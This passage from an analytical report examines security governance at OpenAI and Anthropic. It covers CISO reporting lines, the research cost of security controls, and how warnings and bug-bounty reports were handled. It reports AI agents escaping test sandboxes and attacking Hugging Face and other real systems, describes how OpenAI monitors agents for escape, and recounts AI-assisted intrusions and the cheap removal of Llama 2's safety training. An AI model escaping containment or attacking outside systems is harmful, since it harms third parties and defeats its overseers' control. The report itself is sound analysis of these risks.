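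The committee's greater weakness is that it depends on others for information. Its members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the sandbox failures that preceded the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June and advised that stopping it "was not required". If the committee did not know about this, its power to intervene made no difference.

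OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* says that the committee will benefit from regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams. Of the arrangements OpenAI has described, this is the closest to a direct line between its security staff and its board. It would be more useful if the CISO could also call a meeting, because the most serious problems may need attention before the next scheduled one.

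The committee gained technical expertise in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later advised the US government on testing AI models. He will be a non-voting observer on the corporation's board. Until his appointment, Kolter was the only Foundation director who was not also a director of the corporation. Christiano's appointment apparently meets the restructuring terms' requirement to add a second within a year.

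#### How delay has worked in practice

The clearest use of a power to delay at OpenAI came in August 2026, when the company made certain training runs wait for new controls. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Glaese told reporters that staff could not proceed with their workloads for "as long as it takes to get there." OpenAI stopped work on a model called Astra until it had moved the model to more secure systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company's largest planned training run of its kind was also on hold.

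This was a stronger power than advice, because the length of the delay depended on the controls, not a release date. But the company's leaders imposed the delay after a public embarrassment, and a security engineer who asked for it in May would have found it much harder to get.

In September OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from the public. Jain told CBS News (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*) that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation, and Frenkel and colleagues write that the company's researchers had raised the concerns. It is unclear whether the rules let the researchers block the release themselves or they persuaded someone who could.

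### Anthropic's council, security team and roadmap

In March 2025 Anthropic announced that it would set up an executive risk council and build an in-house security team, according to NBC Los Angeles. It also planned several levels of clearance for employees and incentives for those who report risks internally. Anthropic had said a year earlier that about 8% of its staff already worked in or near security, so the mention of a new team is puzzling. It most likely meant the specialist in-house team it had planned in October 2024.

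A council of executives can settle disputes that a security chief cannot settle alone, such as whether a research group must give up a tool it likes. It can also weaken security if most of its members lead departments that don't want to be slowed down. The NBC report does not cover who sits on Anthropic's council or whether it can stop work, so it is unclear which description fits better. The hardening effort of April 2026 is better evidence of the security team's authority. The team could at least delay other departments' work then, presumably because senior management backed it.

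Anthropic also uses its Frontier Safety Roadmap to get departments to cooperate. It says that many of the roadmap's goals require coordination "across reporting lines" and that publishing them creates a "forcing function". A security manager who needs help from an infrastructure team can point to a public deadline that the whole company has accepted. All full-time employees, the board and the trust that elects part of the board can read the unredacted version, so the infrastructure team has little excuse for not knowing about the goal.

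The pressure is limited, because Anthropic sets the goals, changes them and judges whether it has met them. According to the roadmap's update log, Anthropic had planned to finish the first phase of two "moonshot" security research projects by 15 May 2026. One was a prototype of a highly secure research environment, and the other was a way to check that a model's outputs come from a given set of weights. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic moved the date to 30 September so that it could use the same resources to harden its existing systems.

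That choice seems reasonable, since a company should probably fix basic weaknesses before it designs more ambitious protections, and Anthropic expected the hardening to do more for safety. The roadmap also commits the company to try not to lower its goals merely because it cannot carry them out, and Anthropic attributed the delay to priorities rather than inability. But the two reasons are hard to separate, because a company with enough security engineers would not have had to choose between the projects. The delay may also mean that the team was too small for its plans.

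In October Anthropic wrote that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the first project. It had built prototypes to measure how much extreme security would slow its work, but had not focused on the corresponding physical protections, "in favor of other work". In May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. The hardening work has a target of 1 July 2027. Anthropic also added goals for the physical security of data centres as it builds more of its own.

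According to the log, Anthropic also declined in May to set a new public, dated goal for how long it keeps data, saying that other internal processes would push the work along. This may be true, but outsiders cannot check it. Public deadlines are most useful for work that a company would otherwise put off, but those are also the deadlines it is most tempted to drop.

### Engineering, the chief executive or the board

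A CISO who reports to the head of engineering or product is close to the people who build the systems, so security staff can object to a design early, when it is much quicker to change. According to Yeniçağ, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, made a similar argument for putting the safety team under research, saying it would have a say earlier in decisions about models, products and launches. Sottiaux's initiative also benefits because he can move engineers without asking another department.

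The risk is that this executive also has products to ship. If a security problem would delay a launch, he has to report it to the chief executive, and the delay would embarrass him. Even an honest executive may sincerely think, week after week, that the problem can wait, while the chief executive hears only that the launch is on schedule.

Reporting to the chief executive, or to a president with similar authority, removes that filter. The CISO competes for attention with the heads of research and product as an equal, and one person can order all of them to cooperate. But the chief executive also feels the pressure from competitors and investors most directly. Chief executives are busy, and a CISO whose meetings with them keep getting cancelled has little influence despite the reporting line. If the chief executive sides with research, the CISO can appeal only to the board, if it will listen.

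Board directors can hear complaints about the chief executive, and only they can overrule or replace her. But they are poorly placed to run security day to day. A part-time director cannot decide at short notice whether a firewall rule is safe, and will usually hear about a failed sandbox only if someone inside the company thinks it important enough to mention. A CISO who goes to the board often may also find that other executives stop telling her things, which leaves her with less to report. Boards may have legal reasons to want this information, but those reasons do not give them the technical knowledge to interpret it.

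A developer inside a larger company, such as Google DeepMind or Meta's AI division, also has the parent company's security department to deal with. If that department sets the rules, the developer's managers cannot cut the security budget to protect a launch. But the department may know ordinary corporate networks much better than it knows AI agents, and its chief may have to weigh securing a laboratory's sandbox against protecting billions of users' accounts.

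The experience of OpenAI and Anthropic cannot show which arrangement is safest. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though the company's president was involved in security and a board committee could halt releases. The failure may have come from weak monitoring or poor judgement lower down rather than from this structure. Still, it suggests that authority at the top is not enough if the people who watch the tests cannot stop them.

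A company could combine the three. The CISO would report to the chief executive, have engineers from the product side assigned to her, and meet the board committee regularly without other executives in the room. She and the staff on duty could stop a test or a release for, say, 72 hours without asking anyone. To restart it sooner, the chief executive would have to give reasons in writing, and the committee would receive a copy the same day. This is not a full veto, so a cautious CISO could not block the company indefinitely. RAND advises that security teams at companies facing state attackers should be able to refuse compromises, which would require more authority than this.

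Even if a CISO could stop work for only 72 hours, researchers would lose time to false alarms, and after stopping five harmless tests in a row she might hesitate to stop a sixth. The company could make her less likely to hesitate by promising not to hold reasonable mistakes against her, and by letting the committee, rather than the executive whose launch she delayed, decide whether to dismiss her.

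## Why is security seen as slowing AI development, and is it?

Security measures do slow AI research, but no leading company has published a figure for how much. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that stricter security brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no total in days or dollars. Most companies could absorb a delay of one week a year, but a delay of ten weeks could erase a company's lead over a competitor. The delay also varies greatly from one security control to another.

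### What the controls prevent, and what they delay

Restricting access to code and documents limits what a thief can take through one stolen account and what a disloyal employee can copy. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so staff could read about projects far from their own. Closing such access mainly delays work that involves more than one team. Suppose a researcher's training run starts to fail because another team has changed the program that feeds data to the model. She may find the change in ten minutes if she can read that team's code. Otherwise she has to work out whom to ask, explain why she needs access and wait for an answer, which may take a day. Without access to other teams' notes, she may also repeat an experiment that has already failed elsewhere in the company.

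If a second person has to approve a request, a thief has to deceive or bribe two people instead of one. Most of the delay comes from waiting for the reviewer to become available. A five-minute review can hold up an experiment for three hours if the reviewer is in meetings, or overnight if she works in another time zone. A company can keep several reviewers on duty to shorten the wait, but someone who approves fifty routine requests a day probably won't read the next one carefully.

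Blocking internet traffic makes it harder for an intruder to send model weights out and for an agent to reach other people's systems. It also interrupts ordinary work, because programs download software libraries as they install and many datasets are stored on outside servers. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer described this problem on X in September 2026, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom, writing that training uses many different tools and resources and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments it runs in.

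After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI cut many internet connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. It then had other agents attack its training environments, and they found weaknesses in almost all of these services. In October it announced that it would train its most advanced models without any internet access.

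OpenAI built an "offline world" of indexed and stored web pages so that agents can practise browsing without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* adds that the company considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation". Much of the delay therefore comes from the one-time work of building the copy, though engineers will also have to keep it up to date.

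Some tests are harder to move offline. A cyber test in a sealed sandbox may not show what a model could do to real systems, which have forgotten servers and careless users. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that security specialists were discussing whether to connect their sandboxes to the internet, even though models from at least three firms had already escaped and broken into real victims' systems. For these specialists, isolation may make test results less useful as well as delay them.

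Reviewing internal tools catches holes that researchers open by accident, such as a connection that was added so a test could fetch a file but also lets an agent out of its sandbox. Three people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that employees often modified sandboxes and other tools without always testing the changes for security problems, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI said it now reviews its tools regularly. Review mainly slows small, frequent changes. A researcher might adjust a test environment ten times in an afternoon, and if each adjustment waits an hour for review, the same work takes more than a working day. Reviewing only the changes that affect network connections or permissions would save most of that time, if the company can recognise them reliably.

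Isolated clusters are the most restrictive control, because their computers have no connection to outside networks. A remote attacker has no direct way in and needs an accomplice, a smuggled device or tampered equipment. According to InfoCom, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told *Fortune* that separating AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. A company could instead run a private line to a guarded office, which would be easier on staff but would give attackers another place to target. Engineers in an isolated cluster also lose their usual online tools, including AI agents that write code. An AI company can replace some of these by installing its own models in the cluster, which few other employers can do.

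### An open research culture

Machine learning developed in universities, where researchers discuss unfinished work and build their reputations on what they share. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that openness inside their companies to attract staff and encourage breakthroughs. A rule that employees may read only what their own task requires conflicts with that openness. A researcher browsing a colleague's notes often doesn't know what she is looking for, so she cannot explain to an access manager why she needs them.

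Secrecy also limits who can criticise a project. Researchers outside a restricted project cannot tell whether its methods are sound, and they may suspect that managers restricted it to avoid awkward questions. If the safety team is also shut out, the company may miss a dangerous result. These objections are reasonable, and a security chief who dismisses them as impatience will probably fail to persuade the researchers whose cooperation she needs.

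Many companies also introduce strict controls only after they have grown, so they have to take away freedoms that employees already enjoy. This is harder than hiring people who expect restrictions from the start. Not all researchers object, however. Some OpenAI employees have become more worried about the open approach as the models have improved, according to the people who spoke to Reuters.

### What employees do when security gets in the way

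*The Compliance Budget* (2008) examines the same conflict in ordinary organisations. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organisations about why they did or did not follow security rules. The employees weighed the effort and lost time against the benefits they expected for themselves and their employer. Beautement and colleagues concluded that each person will put up with only a limited amount of effort and lost time, which they called a compliance budget. Every demanding rule uses some of it, and an employee who has used it up is much less likely to follow further rules.

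A useless rule can therefore do harm even if everybody obeys it. A researcher who has already used up her patience on changing passwords and filling in forms may refuse, or quietly avoid, the one procedure that protects the weights. The study explains a pattern, but its 17 interviews are too few to show how common it is or how large the budget might be.

Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse studied the workarounds in *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (2014), based on 118 in-depth interviews in a large multinational organisation. They found that many employees cared about security but thought the official rules made their work impossible, so they invented their own protections. When permission to open files took too long, colleagues shared passwords or sent each other the files. When the approved encrypted drives were inconvenient, people copied data to ordinary ones and tried to keep those drives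 safe. The official security staff usually didn't know about these workarounds, and Kirlappos and colleagues advised them to learn from the workarounds rather than just forbid them.

Neither study covered AI companies, but similar workarounds are easy to imagine there. A researcher who has waited two days for access to a cluster might borrow a colleague's account, and the logs would then record the wrong person. She might also let an agent use her credentials because arranging a separate identity for it takes a week. AI researchers are better than most employees at building workarounds, and their managers may hesitate to discipline people whom a competitor would hire.

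Delay can therefore make a control less secure as well as more expensive. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that companies survey their staff about how stricter rules would affect their work, and it warns that plans that ignore these effects will lead to more inertia. Employees would probably exaggerate some of the disruption, since they have a reason to complain about rules they dislike. But a survey could reveal workarounds that don't appear in the logs, if employees trusted the company not to punish them for honest answers.

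### The incentive argument

Even a company that knows how much its security controls slow development may choose too few of them. Jeffrey Ladish (2024) argued this in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk about defending against the most capable states. He worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, when the whole team was Ladish and one colleague, both part-time.

Adding a security control immediately takes engineers' time and delays releases. Rivals that don't add it can release sooner and win some of the company's customers. The control makes theft of the company's model less likely, but much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people, such as the victims of a cyberattack carried out with the stolen model. The company's safety work would not protect them, because a thief who has the weights can undo it. Ladish's research group removed the safety training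 from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had released, for a few hundred dollars.

Some invented figures illustrate the argument. A control would delay a company's products and cost it $200 million, of which $150 million is profit that moves to its rivals. A theft would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion, and the control would reduce the chance of a theft that year by five percentage points. The company would refuse the control because it would spend $200 million to avoid an expected loss of $50 million. For society, the $150 million that moves to rivals is not a loss, so the control would cost $50 million and prevent an expected loss of $500 million.

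If every company had to adopt the control at once, none would lose customers to a less careful rival. Each would pay $50 million and itself gain $50 million in benefits, so it would have little reason to object. Because of this kind of problem, Ladish concludes that reaching RAND's highest security level will require heavy government involvement.

The argument also weakens the case for a company to improve its security alone for the public's benefit. If two companies have equally capable models and only one protects its weights well, a spy can steal from the other. Adler similarly doubted whether one company should isolate its data centres by itself. This objection is weaker for a company with a clear lead, because a thief could not get an equally capable model elsewhere.

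The strength of the incentive problem depends on how much adequate security costs. Ladish guessed that defending against the most capable states would take about a third of an AI company's budget, but said he had no well-calibrated estimate. He thought existing incentives might be enough for companies to reach RAND's third security level, and for some to reach the fourth, but not the fifth. Some of this spending would do little to slow research. Guards and locked buildings take up little of a researcher's day, and a company that can raise billions can pay for them without cutting experiments. Security engineers who understand AI systems are harder to get because there are few of them.

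Ladish acknowledged that companies have their own reasons to prevent theft, and OpenAI's behaviour in 2025 supports this. It accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of copying its models through distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. According to OODA Loop's *openai clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, a person close to OpenAI's security team said the episode "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous", and the company expanded its security staff "aggressively". Distillation does not require stolen weights, but it threatened OpenAI's business. Under the incentive argument, companies would respond quickly to that kind of threat and more slowly to dangers that mostly affect outsiders.

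Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, described the competition more bluntly, writing on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect themselves from the country's greatest adversaries. His years at OpenAI give the claim some weight, but the quoted passage gives no example of a control that leaders rejected, and he may have been poorly placed to judge other companies' leaders. OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states.

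OpenAI's actions in August 2026 also suggest that "can't" is not literally true. The company delayed important training runs to improve its security, and its executive Mia Glaese said it would meet higher standards "even when doing so affects the pace of our internal development", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*. But this came after the attack on Hugging Face, and DePue may well have been right about what OpenAI's leaders would accept before then.

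### One week or ten

Whether a company can accept a security control depends on how much research it loses. A control that reduces a year's research output by 2% loses the company about one week of work, while one that reduces it by 20% loses about ten weeks. Both percentages are invented, but they illustrate why security staff and researchers can disagree so strongly while both use the word "delay".

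A team working at 80% of its normal speed needs 65 weeks to finish what it would otherwise have done in 52, so its results arrive thirteen weeks late. The delay is longer than the ten weeks of work left at the end of the year because the team does that work at the slower speed too. At 98% of normal speed, the results are only about one week late.

Small delays also add up. If ten controls each take 2% of the output that remains, researchers lose about 18% in total, or more than nine weeks a year. A security manager can therefore be right that the tenth control takes little time, even though researchers are also right that security takes up a large part of their year. A company that approves controls one at a time may never notice the total. It would do better to limit the total time controls take and drop the ones that protect least for the time they take.

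A delay matters more when the field is moving faster. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a British government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks were doubling at least every four months. At that rate, a ten-week delay is more than half a doubling, and a company slightly ahead of its rivals could fall clearly behind. A one-week delay is about 6% of a doubling, which customers would hardly notice. DePue's claim is therefore plausible for the controls that cause the longest delays, but weak for those that cause short ones.

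### What the companies have measured

Anthropic has come closest to measuring how much strict isolation reduces productivity. It ran workloads in its prototypes of a highly secure research environment, but gave no productivity figure when it reported on the work in October 2026. The company thought the loss uncertain enough to test, but outsiders don't know whether it was closer to 2% or 20%.

The company had also looked for the systems that would take longest to change before it could work without outside connections. This is useful because one slow replacement can delay the whole move. The inference systems it plans to isolate soon run trained models. They are probably easier to isolate than research systems because they mainly take in requests and send back answers, while researchers constantly bring in new code and data. So the plan is compatible with the company's doubts in May about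 isolated networks.

The prototypes may underestimate the final slowdown, since Anthropic did not concentrate on the accompanying physical security. Searching people at the door and making them leave their phones outside takes time every day. The tests may also overestimate the slowdown, because staff usually get faster once they know a new system. Research output also has no agreed unit. A company can count experiments per week, but a control that prevents two careless experiments and delays one brilliant one would look better by that measure than it should.

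OpenAI has published one number, an August estimate that checking its models' activity for signs of intrusion or escape adds roughly 20% to the computing power used for the activity it monitors. If monitored activity made up 30% of a company's computing (an invented figure), monitoring would add 6% to the total. Monitoring can also interrupt work. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Researchers therefore lose more time if the alarms are often wrong.

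### Can security and speed go together?

The best evidence that teams can be both fast and secure comes from ordinary software development. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme now at Google Cloud, regularly surveys software professionals about how often their teams release changes, how long a change takes to reach users, how often changes fail and how quickly the teams recover. In its 2021 report, the fastest teams that also met their reliability targets were twice as likely to have built security into their development process.

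DORA's 2022 report found that teams who protected their software supply chain, meaning the outside code and tools their products depend on, tended to deliver better, but only if they already practised continuous integration. This means that programmers combine their work in small pieces and automatic tests check each piece. A security check can then run alongside the other tests and report a problem within minutes, while the programmer still remembers the code. Without such a system, someone has to do the check by hand at the end, when a fault takes much longer to correct.

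DORA's 2019 report found that teams that needed formal approval from someone outside the team, such as a change board or senior manager, were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. It found no evidence that this approval led to fewer failed changes. These findings support researchers' complaints about approvals, but they aren't evidence against every rule that requires a second person to approve. When two researchers approve each other's access to model weights, the reviewer already understands the work and can answer quickly. An AI company could keep that rule and drop a weekly committee that reviews the same requests.

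This evidence only partly answers DePue. DORA relies on what people report about their own teams, and good managers may produce both speed and security without either causing the other. Its respondents mostly build and run software, while AI researchers run experiments with unpredictable results. Its studies don't test whether a company can keep out a foreign intelligence service, or move its research to an isolated cluster, without slowing down. They are most relevant to code review and testing, much of which can be automated.

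AI itself may remove some of the delay. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that models at the company sort almost all initial security alerts before a person sees them, and that it uses its programming agent to find and fix flaws before release. He also described a test on his personal website, where a model found 13 weaknesses in about 15 minutes and fixed them in an hour, but a simple website is a poor stand-in for a research cluster. Brockman was recommending OpenAI's products, and he gave no figures for how long its engineers waited before and after it adopted these tools. An automated reviewer also has to resist attackers who write requests designed to fool it.

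### The time that weak security costs

A fair comparison also includes the time that companies lose when security fails. In 2026 OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and in September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for another 11 days after one of them reached the internet. These pauses lasted 25 days in total. A control that reduces output by 2% uses up about seven days of work a year, so it would have saved as much time as it took if it had prevented just under a third of the paused days. This estimate exaggerates the benefit because it counts each paused day as fully lost, although researchers could continue with other work.

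A control that slows research by 20% takes up the equivalent of 73 days a year, so preventing both of these pauses would not be enough to justify it. A company also can't assume that time spent on security will prevent the next pause. The September escape came after OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its research systems. But adding controls through emergency repairs delays research more than necessary. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped many tasks at once and then had to check whether each one could safely resume. It could have done at least some of that work earlier, while the research continued.

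Pausing training after a security incident gives companies a selfish reason to contain their agents, because an agent that attacks another company is likely to be noticed. It gives them less reason to prevent espionage. Ladish argues that most attacks by states are never detected, and a company that doesn't know its weights were stolen will not stop training to find out how.

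## What happened when people reported security problems?

OpenAI fixed specific flaws that outsiders could demonstrate, in one case about 14 hours after the report. Employees who warned about broader weaknesses, such as too little monitoring of model tests, say that executives did little or put the release schedule first. Most of the evidence comes from two investigations of OpenAI in autumn 2026, by Reuters and *The New York Times*. Journalists have reported much less about how other AI companies treat such warnings.

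### Early warnings at OpenAI

Some OpenAI employees were raising security concerns before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express that cited five people familiar with the matter. The employees argued to senior leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology fairly easily. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

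OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, replied that the company's recent actions "show that program doing its job: identifying risks and responding decisively". That reply concerns the security programme of 2026, but the complaint goes back at least four years. The current CISO, Dane Stuckey, joined in October 2024, so the earliest warnings went to other people.

### The 2023 intrusion and Aschenbrenner's memo

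In 2023 an outsider got into OpenAI's Slack, the messaging service its staff use, and took details about the GPT-4 model. OpenAI told Reuters that the hacker reached only channels open to the whole company, but employees had discussed the design of the company's technology there. Jackson (2024) reports in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* that the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

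OpenAI's executives told the staff about the breach in April 2023, and also told the board. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. Jackson adds that they did not tell law enforcement either, because they believed the hacker had no link to a foreign government. A company can rarely be sure of that, or of who might later buy what an intruder took. OpenAI said it had found and fixed the underlying problem, but some employees still worried that a state could get in by another route.

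One of them was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI systems. Three people told Reuters that in 2023 he wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". The title apparently meant that China could infiltrate the company and benefit from its discoveries. He shared the memo with some board members after the intrusion. The board's response is not public.

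OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in spring 2024. He said the company had fired him for leaking other information and argued that the dismissal was politically motivated, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a syndicated *New York Times* report. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI told the *Times* the dismissal had nothing to do with the memo, and cites a report in The Information that Aschenbrenner had allegedly leaked information to journalists. OpenAI also rejected his description of its security.

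Both sides therefore agree that OpenAI gave leaking as its reason for firing Aschenbrenner, but they disagree about whether it was the real reason. Outsiders can't settle this, and neither can most of OpenAI's employees. The employees' uncertainty matters more for security, because any of them who suspect he was fired over the memo have a reason to keep quiet, even if OpenAI's account is true. Nine current and former employees added to the suspicion in June 2024 when, according to the NZ Herald, they accused the company of using hardball tactics against people who wanted to speak up, though their main concern was the danger of AI systems rather than theft.

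### Shared code and unreviewed tools

The most specific complaint Reuters collected was about OpenAI's shared code repository, or "monorepo", which let staff read about projects far from their own. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code.

The repository's size and complexity may have protected it for a long time, because a thief had to work out which parts were valuable. AI agents can now sift through that much material, so the risk grew without anyone changing the repository. A manager who judged the risk acceptable in 2022 needed to reassess it in 2026.

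OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither the model weights nor all of its code. One of Reuters's sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. The employees' warnings may have prompted the restrictions, but nobody has said whether they did or when the restrictions began.

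Three people also told Reuters about the unreviewed changes to sandboxes and other internal tools, which OpenAI says it now reviews regularly. They described the danger as an attack by outsiders. They had identified a weak spot but, as far as Reuters reports, did not foresee that OpenAI's own agents would break out of a test environment, as happened in July 2026.

### The emails about model tests

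Months before that breakout, two employees emailed senior executives to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models appropriately during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to Frenkel and colleagues, who saw messages from the exchange. The employees said no additional security measures followed.

The *Times* article says that executives ignored the two employees, but it also reports that the employees got an answer. If an executive never reads a warning, the company needs a better way of delivering it. These executives apparently read the warning and put the schedule first, so delivering it again would probably have produced the same reply. The employees needed to take it to someone else who was not responsible for the release date.

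Staff also asked about vulnerabilities in the software that OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. They told the *Times* that the company brushed their questions aside or acted on them too slowly, which implies that it did act on some of them. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, said the company took all security concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting safety issues and recognised "a need to move faster". The article quotes no denial of the emails. None of this establishes whether closer monitoring would have stopped the agents.

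### Hacktron and OpenAI

On 25 July 2026, researchers from the security firm Hacktron got into OpenAI's internal code while taking part in its bug bounty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*. They had help from Claude Opus 5, a model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. An older Claude model had failed at the same job.

The three researchers combined a bug in the software behind OpenAI's public help forum with a weakness in OpenAI's own login system. This let them take over several employees' accounts for ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and then reach an internal repository. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Take Over OpenAI Staff Accounts* (2026), they went from first look to internal access in under 72 hours. They proposed a harmless change to the code to prove their access, then stopped. They say they neither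 studied nor downloaded the source code.

Reuters reports that the systems Hacktron reached included the monorepo. Employees had warned that too many accounts could read it, and Hacktron showed that an outsider could use one of those accounts.

OpenAI's first response was hostile. According to Frenkel and colleagues, Stuckey wrote in a Slack channel shared with the researchers that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. Mohan Pedhapati, one of the researchers, said, "We just felt like they were angry at us." Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500.

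OpenAI may have had a reasonable objection. It said the award "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse", the company whose software runs the forum. A company can invite people to attack its own systems, but it can't authorize attacks on a supplier. But criminals don't ask for permission, so a test that excludes the supplier's product misses a route they would use.

By Hacktron's own account, OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the report, despite the bad start. The *Times* article says that OpenAI initially disregarded the independent researchers who contacted it. That describes this case poorly, because OpenAI responded quickly even though its CISO was annoyed.

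Pedhapati also criticised OpenAI for problems that it could not fix overnight. He said that it still had the security practices of a start-up and relied on other companies' software for critical work. "Why are you using Slack to build your nuclear Manhattan projects?" he asked. The route he found could have given him full access to employees' Slack messages, three years after another intruder had taken details of GPT-4 from the same service. Zhang, Hacktron's chief executive, writes in *Partnering with OpenAI* that OpenAI has since hired Hacktron to test its connections with third-party services.

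### Objective-See and the official channel

In September 2026 the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy risks, reported a flaw in ChatGPT to OpenAI. If an attacker had already compromised a user's device, the flaw exposed the user's entire chat history and let the attacker interact invisibly with the user's browser sessions.

Patrick Wardle, a software analyst at the foundation, told the *Times* that the report languished in the official bug bounty programme. It reached the right engineers only after he contacted Stuckey and friends at OpenAI, who were all responsive. OpenAI fixed the flaw and acknowledged it in its release notes without giving details.

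Pusateri's statement that OpenAI took immediate action on flaws that independent researchers reported fits Hacktron's experience but not Wardle's. A researcher with fewer connections than Wardle might have waited much longer with the same finding. A similar flaw in 2024 also reached OpenAI indirectly. A data engineer found that the ChatGPT app for Mac stored conversations unencrypted, and OpenAI released a fix after the news site The Verge told it about the problem, Jackson reports.

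OpenAI paid the foundation $500, which Wardle called low for such a severe flaw. One reason for the low payment may be that an attacker must already control the device to use the flaw, and could then do plenty of damage without it. The $6,500 that Hacktron received is harder to justify. Three people showed that an outsider could reach OpenAI's internal code, which works out to about $2,170 each, and a foreign intelligence service would presumably have paid far more for the same access.

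OpenAI appears to have reached a similar conclusion. In a November post, which the Romanian news agency Mediafax reproduced, the company said it would more than quadruple its rewards for critical findings and pay up to $172,000, including bonuses, for exceptional ones. Higher rewards will attract more reports, and probably more worthless ones too. Unless OpenAI also hires people to read them, a report like Wardle's could wait even longer.

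### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, Cathedral Systems, a security start-up founded by former staff of the US government's cost-cutting service DOGE, spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's software directly. It then used AI agents, which in less than 12 hours found a way in through business software that Anthropic buys from other companies, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

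The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. According to Inc. Russia's summary of a *Washington Post* report, staff had discussed the company's most advanced models in some of those messages. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had got into a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with its models.

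Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off the access the same day. It then switched off the affected services until their suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws. If this is accurate, Anthropic's detection staff did better than OpenAI's appear to have done against Hacktron, since none of the accounts of that case mentions an alarm. But Anthropic claimed to have flagged only "some" of the activity, so it may have learned of the rest from Cathedral's report.

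Anthropic said that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security consequences and had broken the bug bounty's terms by not disclosing everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral said that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Alex Stamos, the CISO of the AI company Cognition, examined the findings and called them serious. He thought they showed a gap in how Anthropic deals with outside software suppliers, and that Anthropic could have done better.

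According to RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили захист за 12 годин*, a developer who publicly resigned from Anthropic in September had criticised the company for discussing critical work on ordinary messaging services such as Slack. A few weeks later, Cathedral's agents were reading Anthropic's Slack messages. Pedhapati criticised OpenAI for much the same thing, so this weakness is probably common in the industry.

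### The hidden recorder

On about 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company determined that someone had installed it about two days earlier, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Camera footage from several dates before the discovery showed an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national hired in July 2025, near the room, which he had no authority to enter.

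Federal agents arrested him on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, for which he faces up to five years in prison. No court has tried the case, and he is presumed innocent.

The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* reports prosecutors' allegations that he asked a workplace AI tool about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and executives' whereabouts, and that a chatbot account linked to his wife contained questions about building a recorder. According to a court filing cited by Reuters, he also looked up documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture. Prosecutors also say that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets his wife and infant son used to leave the United States in October, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI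 engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). His lawyers did not respond to Reuters.

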